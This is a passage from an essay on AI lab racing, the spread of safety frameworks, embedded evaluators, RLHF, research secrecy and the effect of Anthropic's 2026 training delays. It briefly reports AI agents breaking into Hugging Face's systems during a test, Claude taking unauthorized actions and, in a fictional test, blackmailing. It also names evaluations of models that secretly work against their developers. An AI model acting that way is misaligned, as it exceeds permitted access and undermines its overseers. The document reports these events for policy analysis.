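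R1 seems to have had more influence on what OpenAI gave away. On January 31, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. A follower's launch may therefore have led a frontier lab to share more, which helps other developers even if the most advanced models improve no faster.

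Chinese companies also reacted quickly. On January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max and compared it favorably with DeepSeek's V3. In February, Baidu said it would make its chatbot free and open-source its next main model, although its chief executive, Robin Li, had long defended closed models.

Again, much of the research had started earlier. Alibaba had previewed a reasoning model called QwQ in November 2024, and Moonshot published its own, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. These companies were probably responding to o1, or had reached the idea themselves. R1 clearly changed their prices and release policies, but there is little sign that it prompted their work on reasoning.

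### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

Most outside observers can see when a lab releases a model but not how fast its research is moving. Between August and October 2026, METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

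The estimate is very uncertain and applies to well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

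If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and everything else, including any extra effort in response to rivals, for 0.2. On these figures, a lab can speed up a lot without a rival's launch. But competition may be one reason Anthropic started using AI in its research so quickly, in which case some of the 0.8 is also an effect of competition. METR's analysis can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of competition.

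METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) might itself prompt rivals to race harder. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The main conclusions remained, so other labs learned that a competitor had roughly doubled its pace, probably by using AI, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead. They learned little about how to achieve the same speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says many people now expect advanced AI sooner because of the assessment. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) It is too early to tell whether any lab has changed its plans.

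### Would rivals race as hard anyway?

Defenders of a leading lab can reply that its rivals would have plenty of reasons to hurry even without its launches. They want customers, their investors expect growth, and they would still face several other competitors if one lab stopped launching products. History gives this reply some support. Google had its own chatbots before ChatGPT, and American companies had planned their data centers before R1.

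Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much one lab matters. If one of three racing labs cut its research almost to zero, the other two would reduce theirs from 50 percent of compute to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 57 percent, which is only 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Rivals might even speed up slightly in response to a modest slowdown by one lab, if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps. On these assumptions the reply is mostly right, but a lab that races still speeds up its rivals somewhat.

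People inside the labs also say that competition strongly influences their pace. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

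The signatories' account is more credible because they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow all frontier AI development, which could cost their employers money. Some doubt remains, since blaming competition is convenient for people who want to keep going. Their account also describes pressure from strong rivals in general and doesn't show that any one launch increased it. A lab's launches may matter mainly because, over the years, they make it a strong rival.

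The industry has so far agreed on safety measures but not on speed. In late September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily committed to internal controls and outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan calculates that if such audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the labs might also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the extra compute from their customers. In this calculation, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. It falls to 4 percent if the same increase in safety research comes with a common limit on speed.

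## Do published safety research and practices spread caution, capability or both?

A lab that pushes its rivals to hurry may also push them to be more careful. Anthropic's strategy depends on making rivals more careful, which Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top".

### Amodei's argument

In the November 2026 essay, Amodei describes how Anthropic could make the whole industry safer. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they may match its practices to compete for staff. The public can use the risk analyses it shares to oversee AI companies better.

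Amodei gives the most detail on how recruitment spreads responsible practices. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of one of these practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. Amodei thinks Anthropic influences other companies most when it leads the industry, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

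Amodei concludes that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy", but his evidence is thin. He names no practice, company or date in the recruiting story. The story also can't show whether AI is less risky than it would have been without Anthropic, which is the main question. Answering that would mean weighing the caution Anthropic has caused against the speed, and Amodei measures neither. Outsiders can at least check whether other companies copied Anthropic's practices, because most of them publish their policies.

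### Written safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and required stricter safeguards for any model that crossed one. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Reviewing the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it encouraged both companies to publish their frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts 11 companies that have adopted frameworks since Anthropic's and says many modeled theirs on it.

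Anthropic was one of several influences. It credited the basic idea to ARC Evals, the group that became METR, so another lab might have gone first if Anthropic hadn't. Governments also pressed for frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025. Williams and Freund also counted twelve a year later, including Anthropic, so the spread appears to have stalled.

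Many followers had not published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six companies that had made the Seoul promise but had no framework yet. Three of them, 01.AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, were Chinese. DeepSeek and Moonshot had not signed in Seoul. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of domestic commitments, which included having testers try to make their models misbehave. That is some sign of caution spreading, but a promise to test is weaker than a published rule about what to do if a model fails.

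A framework is also much easier to copy than the work it describes. METR's *Published company policies* offers a draft that "pre-frontier" developers can adapt, but a small company that adopts it still needs staff who can run the tests and managers willing to delay a product because of the results.

There is some evidence that companies copied safety practices as well as written policies. In May 2025, Anthropic began using classifiers to block requests and answers that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says some other companies have since added similar classifiers. OpenAI, for example, put comparable protections on its ChatGPT agent that July, though its own framework already called for them. These classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate users, so adopting them is better evidence of caution than publishing a policy. Developers that release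 open weights can't copy this practice effectively, because anyone can run the model without the classifier.

Anthropic had less success getting rivals to match its most demanding commitments, and after two and a half years of setting an example, it stopped counting on them to do so. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It also turned some security standards, including protection against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that a company keeping such commitments alone would fall behind less careful rivals.

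Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Loopholes can spread too. In 2024, Anthropic broadened a clause that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. But Anthropic's new policy also commits it to trying to match any competitor's safeguards that prove more effective, if the cost is comparable.

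The frameworks may have had more influence through legislation. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and both Anthropic and Williams and Freund say that the voluntary versions helped shape these rules. These laws also cover companies that wouldn't have volunteered, but may not cover smaller followers. California's law applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold 25 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

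### Model reports and embedded evaluators

The practice of publishing a safety report with each model began before Anthropic adopted it. Google researchers proposed short "model cards" in 2018, and OpenAI published a much longer system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic released a similar report for Claude 2 that July.

Companies have published model cards inconsistently. In spring 2025, Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one because it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier. DeepSeek's original R1 paper, from January 2025, had no safety evaluation. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* that September, included one, and DeepSeek judged R1 about as safe as GPT-4o. Peer review may have influenced DeepSeek's decision to add the evaluation more than other companies' example did.

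Since February 2026, Anthropic has also committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover some models it uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead despite the risks. In March, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company did this in a structured way.

Rivals were much quicker to promise embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team access similar to an employee's, so that it could examine the company's training process as well as its finished models. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Altman responded on September 12 by making the same pledge for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also posted about the idea by September 18, when the AI Evaluator Forum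 welcomed the companies' calls for it in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

Anthropic started giving METR this access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

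| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
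| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI copied only part of the practice. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators' access was very narrow. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

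The evaluators' independence is also open to question. AI Evaluator Forum's letter, signed by more than 100 people, asks companies to choose evaluators that have no other significant business with them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role closely resembles contract work for OpenAI, though Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from the company. A similar question applies to Anthropic, which announced a large business partnership in December 2025 with one of its other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture.

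Anthropic's move may explain why Altman promised so much so quickly, but OpenAI probably had other reasons to let evaluators in. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, and Altman made his pledge after details of the attack had shaken the field, according to NPR. The government was also pressing for oversight, and was considering making the voluntary White House accord, which includes audits, legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. OpenAI presented its program as a way of meeting that accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge.

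### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some safety research spreads capability directly, because the same method makes a model both safer and more useful. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, wanted to train AI on goals that people can recognize but can't easily write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, the robot had learned to do a backflip.

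OpenAI later applied the idea to GPT-3 and described the result, InstructGPT, in early 2022. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers.
3. The language model answered more prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to produce answers that scored higher. A penalty kept it from changing too much from the version trained in the first step.

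The reward model turns rankings into scores by assuming that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible, so no one has to define a good answer.

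The results served both safety and capability. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The contractors also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model, RLHF took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. Any developer with a working language model could therefore use RLHF to make a much better product with little additional compute.

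OpenAI used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT, and many other companies adopted it. Anthropic published its own version in April 2022, along with data on people's preferences. In July 2023, Meta described using more than a million human comparisons to train Llama 2 and released the chat model's weights. Alibaba reported using the same three steps for its Qwen models that September. The last stage of DeepSeek's training for R1, which rewarded helpful and harmless answers, descends from this work.

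RLHF, a safety method, reached Chinese and open-weight developers, and some caution came with it, since companies also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. But developers had a commercial reason to adopt RLHF, and they have no such reason to accept embedded evaluators or expensive security. RLHF also lets developers choose what to reward, so they can use it to train a model that is very helpful and refuses almost nothing.

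It is harder to say how much RLHF sped up the field. Christiano, who helped invent the method and so had a personal stake in the question, argued in 2023 that training on good examples, as in RLHF's first step, worked nearly as well for the products of the time. He also thought other developers were increasingly likely to adopt RLHF anyway as models improved. If he was right, the safety researchers who invented it made chatbots arrive only slightly sooner. Even a small change in timing could have mattered, though, because ChatGPT's launch had a large effect on Google and investors.

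### Should safety researchers stop publishing?

In 2024, Tamsin Leake, who researches alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), urged people working on AI safety to stop publishing nearly all their ideas and results about AI. Leake argued that aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is much harder than building one, and that far more people are trying to build one, so a published idea will probably help the builders more. In Leake's view, safety researchers need to finish first, so they should ask whether a result helps safety more than capability, not just whether it helps safety. Leake thought results almost never meet that test, and that even a small net benefit to capability was worth avoiding.

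One critic replied that if more than ten times as many people work on capability as on safety, and both groups are equally good, then even moving every safety researcher to capability work would speed it up by less than 10 percent. But if safety researchers stopped publishing and their work slowed by half, the critic argued, the world would lose half its progress on safety.

The critic's comparison can be made more exact. Suppose that there are exactly ten capability researchers for each safety researcher, and that a safety researcher's published work helps capability k times as much as a capability researcher's work does. Publishing then makes capability advance 1 + 0.1k times as fast. If secrecy would halve the speed of safety research, publishing makes it twice as fast as it would otherwise be. Publishing helps safety more than capability as long as

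1 + 0.1k < 2

which means that k must be less than 10. Ordinary safety research would have to be ten times as useful for capability as research aimed at capability, which is hard to believe.

The result depends heavily on the assumed slowdown. If secrecy slowed safety research by only 5 percent, because researchers could still share results privately with colleagues, the limit on k would fall to about 0.5, which some safety research might well exceed. Rare results also help capability far more than the average suggests, and RLHF may be one of them. The critic was skeptical of that example and disputed that safety research advances capability more than capability research does. He thought people worried about safety may well have sped up AI considerably, but by working directly on capability. Anthropic's founders, who led the training of GPT-3 while at OpenAI, fit that description.

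Other critics thought Leake overestimated how useful an untested idea is. Capability researchers already have more ideas than they can test, and they tend to ignore new ones that lack strong experimental evidence. On this view, a safety researcher who finds a cheaper way to train models and confirms it by experiment should think hard before publishing, but few safety papers contain such a result. Researchers who work in secret also get less criticism, so they are more likely to pursue mistaken ideas for a long time. This is a particular problem in alignment, which has few agreed tests of whether a method works.

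Much of the disagreement is about how useful current safety research is. If nearly all of it does nothing to make a superintelligence safe, as Leake seems to believe, slowing it by half does almost no harm, and even a slight boost to capability is too much. If it is useful, the critic's arithmetic strongly supports publishing most of it.

### The safety research that labs keep private

Others complain that labs publish too little of their safety research. OpenAI promised in its Charter to share more of it over time, but Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former staff told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to publish work that might help competitors or make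 its Gemini models look bad. Anthropic researchers have described more freedom to publish, though they weigh the value of a paper against the time it takes to write.

Lack of time probably explains much of the unpublished work, since preparing a paper can take weeks that a team could spend on its next project. Publishing can also damage a company's reputation. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test built around a fictional company. Many news stories treated this as a fault specific to Claude, although models from other companies did the same in later tests. A lab that had run a similar test without publishing the results would have avoided the bad press.

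When labs keep safety research secret, several teams may unknowingly spend time and compute on the same problem, and a developer may release a model without a safeguard that another lab already has. A 2025 study found similar secrecy among companies developing self-driving cars, which were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. If safety attracts customers and recruits, as Amodei argues, a company has reason to improve its safety methods but also to keep the best ones to itself.

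Labs are also reluctant to publish some safety methods because those methods help build stronger models. Scalable oversight, for example, aims to let people supervise AI whose work they can't easily check. A lab that could do this well could also train its models on harder tasks.

Anthropic presents embedded evaluators as a partial solution. The evaluators can see information about training and compute that the company won't publish, then tell the public what they concluded about the risks. Their conclusions can still encourage rivals, as METR's November report on Anthropic's faster pace might.

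Labs can also share safety research privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, exchange information about safety and security under a formal agreement. This could help leading labs avoid duplicating work without making their methods public. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and most other followers are outside the group, so it does little to make them more careful.

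## Does holding back research and models slow followers down?

When a leading lab has held back a model or its method, another developer has usually produced something comparable within four to seven months. Full access might have shortened that time, so each case of withholding is a natural experiment, though a rough one, because labs seldom hold back everything at once and followers may get more chips and money in the meantime.

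### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and described how the model worked, but released only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own account, explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others and automate online abuse. Although OpenAI wasn't trying to slow its rivals, outsiders went without the largest version for nine months.

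| Month in 2019 | Version OpenAI released | Outside copies of the largest version |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | None known |
| May | 355 million, with sample text from all four versions | None known |
| June | None | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, describes his own copy |
| August | 774 million | Students at Brown University publish a copy's weights |
| November | 1.5 billion, the largest | |

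Leahy intended to publish his copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he complained at length about Google's documentation for the chips and software he had used. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown did release their model, partly to show that others could copy GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy. Their release cut the wait for a model of that size from nine months to six.

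Withholding weights probably delays followers longer when training is expensive. Students could afford to train a copy of GPT-2, but a year later EleutherAI could not replicate GPT-3 from its published design because it lacked the chips.

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI could no longer rely on obscurity once it had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions. They also admitted that before the announcement OpenAI was unsure whether or how quickly other labs would develop similar systems, and that afterwards it mostly failed to find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had got. A lab can't judge how much time it gains by withholding a model unless it knows when others would have a similar one anyway.

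The staged release may also have encouraged other developers to be cautious. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator, Grover, in stages, and Hugging Face decided not to release some of its internal models.

### Delayed papers

A lab can also finish its research and wait before publishing it. In the GPT-3 case studies, Ben Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have had its GPT-3 paper ready four months sooner, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both labs seem to have waited partly to understand the models' possible harms before many people had access to something similar. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, because GPT-3 strongly influenced other developers and the Gopher paper contained useful lessons about training large models.

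This is a judgment from two cases, but the reasoning is sound for GPT-3. If a developer began its own large model only after seeing GPT-3, a four-month delay in the paper delayed that model by about four months. The reasoning is weaker for Gopher because Naver announced a similar model in May 2021, while DeepMind was still withholding Gopher, so followers already knew that others could match GPT-3. They missed only the training advice, and nobody has measured how much it would have helped them.

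Google DeepMind later made such delays routine with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers, which became public in April 2025. Suppose Google has a new training method in January, and a follower needs three months to put a published method to use. The follower would have it working in April without the embargo and in October with it, unless someone else publishes an equivalent method first. If DeepSeek does so in February, the follower is ready in May, only one month later than it would have been without the embargo.

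Chinese developers have since published many of their methods, so the second outcome may be common. The lag of open-weight models is weak evidence either way. Epoch AI's average for that lag has risen by only about a month, and many other things, including chip shortages, could have caused such a small increase.

### Evidence from contests

Programming contests allow a cleaner comparison because organizers can decide when contestants see one another's work. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examined how people set new records, using 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine settings, including superconductor research, AI benchmarks, data-science contests and Formula 1 racing. In all nine, records came in bursts separated by long gaps.

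Yin and Wang explain the bursts with a model in which every solution has many components. A contestant can try to beat the record with a completely new solution, or by changing a single component of the best existing one until it improves. Most records come from changing single components, which only people who can see the best solution can do. The model therefore predicts that a field will set records faster when everyone shares their work.

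They tested this on 19 contests in which programmers looked for good solutions to very hard computing problems. In the earlier contests, everyone could see every entry immediately. In some later ones, the organizers hid the entries for the first two days. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as the closed phases over the same length of time.

In data-science contests with hidden entries, secrecy also favored whoever was ahead. The record holder's chance of setting another record fell roughly in proportion to 1/ln n, where n is the number of attempts so far, while everyone else's fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. Between the 100th and 10,000th attempts, the record holder's chance would halve, while everyone else's would fall to a hundredth of what it had been.

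Yin and Wang expect similar effects among AI developers, with open ones advancing the frontier faster together and closed ones protecting their lead, but they did not use their AI benchmark data to test openness. They also counted records without weighing the size of each improvement. Someone who copies the best entry can set a record with a tiny change, so 2.3 times as many records may mean much less than 2.3 times as much progress.

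The contests probably exaggerate the effect openness would have on AI development. A contestant can copy a winning program in seconds and test a change almost for free, but a follower that learns a lab's method must still pay to train a model. Many researchers inside a frontier lab can also build on the company's best model even if outsiders can't see it. But the contests were short, and a lab's private advantages could accumulate for years.

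Fogelson and colleagues, who assume that all developers benefit from better methods, also warn that followers could catch up much more slowly if leaders kept their innovations private. As long as some progress still reached everyone, though, followers would eventually approach the leaders' results on tests with a maximum score.

### What Anthropic held back in 2026

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April 2026, and rivals had models of similar ability about five months later. Followers have taken about as long to match models on general sale, so restricting access doesn't seem to have slowed them much. But Anthropic also keeps its training methods secret for the models it sells, so this comparison tests only the effect of restricting access to the finished model.

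Anthropic also slowed its own work that summer. After two incidents involving its models, it paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading labs to disclose such a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It used the time to improve monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where its models run. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Chinese developers kept releasing models during the pause, but they had been working on those models for some time, so the pause had little chance to affect those releases.

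On November 30, Amodei announced several further steps:

- Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants time to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, and it may extend the delay.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model during further testing.
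- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later ones more capable.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American frontier companies usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, which suggests investors didn't expect much commercial damage, though other news may have affected the price.

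### Why a six-week delay may cost only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) explains that the group's model delays one pretraining run by six weeks but lets the rest of Anthropic's research continue.

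Researchers can use those weeks to test new methods, improve existing models with reinforcement learning and have those models help with programming. They can then apply what they learned to the new model when pretraining starts in January. The AI Futures Project therefore estimates that only about 5 to 7 percent of the 42 days becomes a real delay.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also covers only the pretraining delay, and Anthropic's other decisions could slow its research more. Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees from the teams that build its models.

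The AI Futures Project has made similar estimates for stricter measures. The estimate for a limit on compute comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes capping the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |
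| 14-day wait before using a new model in research | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | The wait applies throughout the takeoff |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capability research | About a year until an intelligence explosion | It starts in January 2027 |

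The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect than the six-week delay because Anthropic would repeat it with each new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Research would also continue during the wait, because researchers would keep using the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, for example, going without it for 14 days would set research back by 14 × (1 − 1/1.2), or a little over two days.

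These results come from one group's model of a process that hasn't happened, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. Still, critics can reach a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if each 14-day wait stopped research completely, six waits would add only 84 days.

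Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the training delay is a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose Anthropic if it were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead.

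None of these estimates shows how much followers would slow down. When a leader delays its own progress, followers can narrow the gap, and in Gan's diffusion equation they slow down only gradually, as they have less left to copy. The pause in general release is more likely to affect followers soon, because they can't buy answers from a model that isn't on sale. Anonymous sources have already blamed safeguards against distillation for delays at Moonshot and Z.ai. In early December, it was too soon to tell whether the pause had delayed followers too.

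A third commenter thought Anthropic might feel able to slow down because distillation had become harder and Chinese developers were falling behind. If so, withholding models can help safety even if it delays followers by only a few weeks, as long as the leader spends that time on precautions.

### How secrets get out

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can give the whole model away at once. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online in 2022 and planned to publish the weights afterward, but the weights leaked 12 days later. In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA weights leaked, and other developers quickly built a family of models on them.

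Outright theft is harder to assess. By late 2022, Cottier had found no case of anyone leaking or stealing a model like GPT-3, and two people who worked on security at Anthropic couldn't think of one either. But a developer may never notice that its model was stolen, and the incentive to steal models has grown as they have become more valuable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), developers probably neglect protecting unpublished methods even more than protecting weights. A short description of a method can be enough to help a competitor, and many employees may need to know the method.

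Employees can also take methods with them when they leave. Contracts and trade-secret law may stop them from disclosing specific information, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that they can still use their general expertise in a new job. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that the founders of Thinking Machines had spent an average of three to four years at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's founders had left after two to four years there.

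A rough calculation shows how quickly this could spread a secret. Suppose that employees stay for 3.5 years on average and leave independently of one another at a constant rate. If 20 people know a method, the chance that at least one leaves within six months is

1 − e^(−20 × 0.5 / 3.5) ≈ 94 percent

If only five people know it, the chance is about 51 percent. The true departure rate is probably lower, because people who left to start companies are not typical of all employees. Someone who leaves may also keep quiet, or go to a company that already uses the method.

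When researchers change companies, they may spread technical capability more than caution. *Pathways to AGI* finds that researchers who leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new companies tend to be those most interested in safety, while commercially minded people stay or return. The people who leave take technical knowledge to other developers, and OpenAI loses some of its most cautious staff.

Employees also talk about their work. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected news of AI milestones to spread because insiders leak it and people in the industry like to boast about their systems. Such talk probably reveals that something works more often than how it works. OpenAI failed to learn how others' attempts to copy GPT-2 were going, which suggests that even friendly contacts may not reveal much about work in progress.

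Followers can study a model once a lab sells it, even if the lab hides part of it. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers, but DeepSeek matched o1 on major tests 130 days after OpenAI announced it.

Labs have had more success hiding finished models they don't sell. DeepMind kept Gopher quiet for a year, and OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. There is much less evidence on how long training methods stay secret. The time until someone builds a comparable model doesn't show how long a method stayed secret, because the follower may have used a different one. Outsiders also can't count the methods that are still secret.

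### The costs of secrecy

If labs keep their best models to themselves, outsiders can't check how dangerous the models are or how carefully the labs use them. Twenty of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* gave a clear view on whether labs would release models able to do AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models internal, and four expected public release. One interviewee called the resulting lack of information "a big risk factor".

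A lab can allow some outside checking without releasing a model to everyone. During GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI gave four research organizations access to study its possible misuse, its biases and ways to detect text it generated. Each agreement required a lot of negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues note that every additional partner increases the chance of a leak.

Computer security offers a precedent for greater openness. Companies long argued that disclosing how their products worked would harm innovation, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds that the industry became more transparent without apparent serious damage. The comparison supports disclosing flaws and test results more than training methods. Users can demand a repair once they know about a software flaw, but publishing a better way to train models also helps every competitor with enough chips.

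Secrecy can also leave governments and the public unprepared. If the length of tasks models can handle doubles every four months, a lab that keeps its best models private for a year will have models that can handle tasks eight times as long as the public has seen. Announcing a model without releasing it can reduce this problem. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, Claudia Plattner, called for a German AI safety institute. However, competitors also learned from the announcement what a model could now do.

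Holding back models may also concentrate power in very few people. Some interviewees suggested that companies could sell weaker models while keeping the full versions for themselves. A company that did this could use its best model to improve the next one, much as the record holders in Yin and Wang's closed contests kept building on entries nobody else could see. Its executives might then control a much more capable AI than anyone outside the company knew about.

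### Should a lab tell the world how close it is to AGI?

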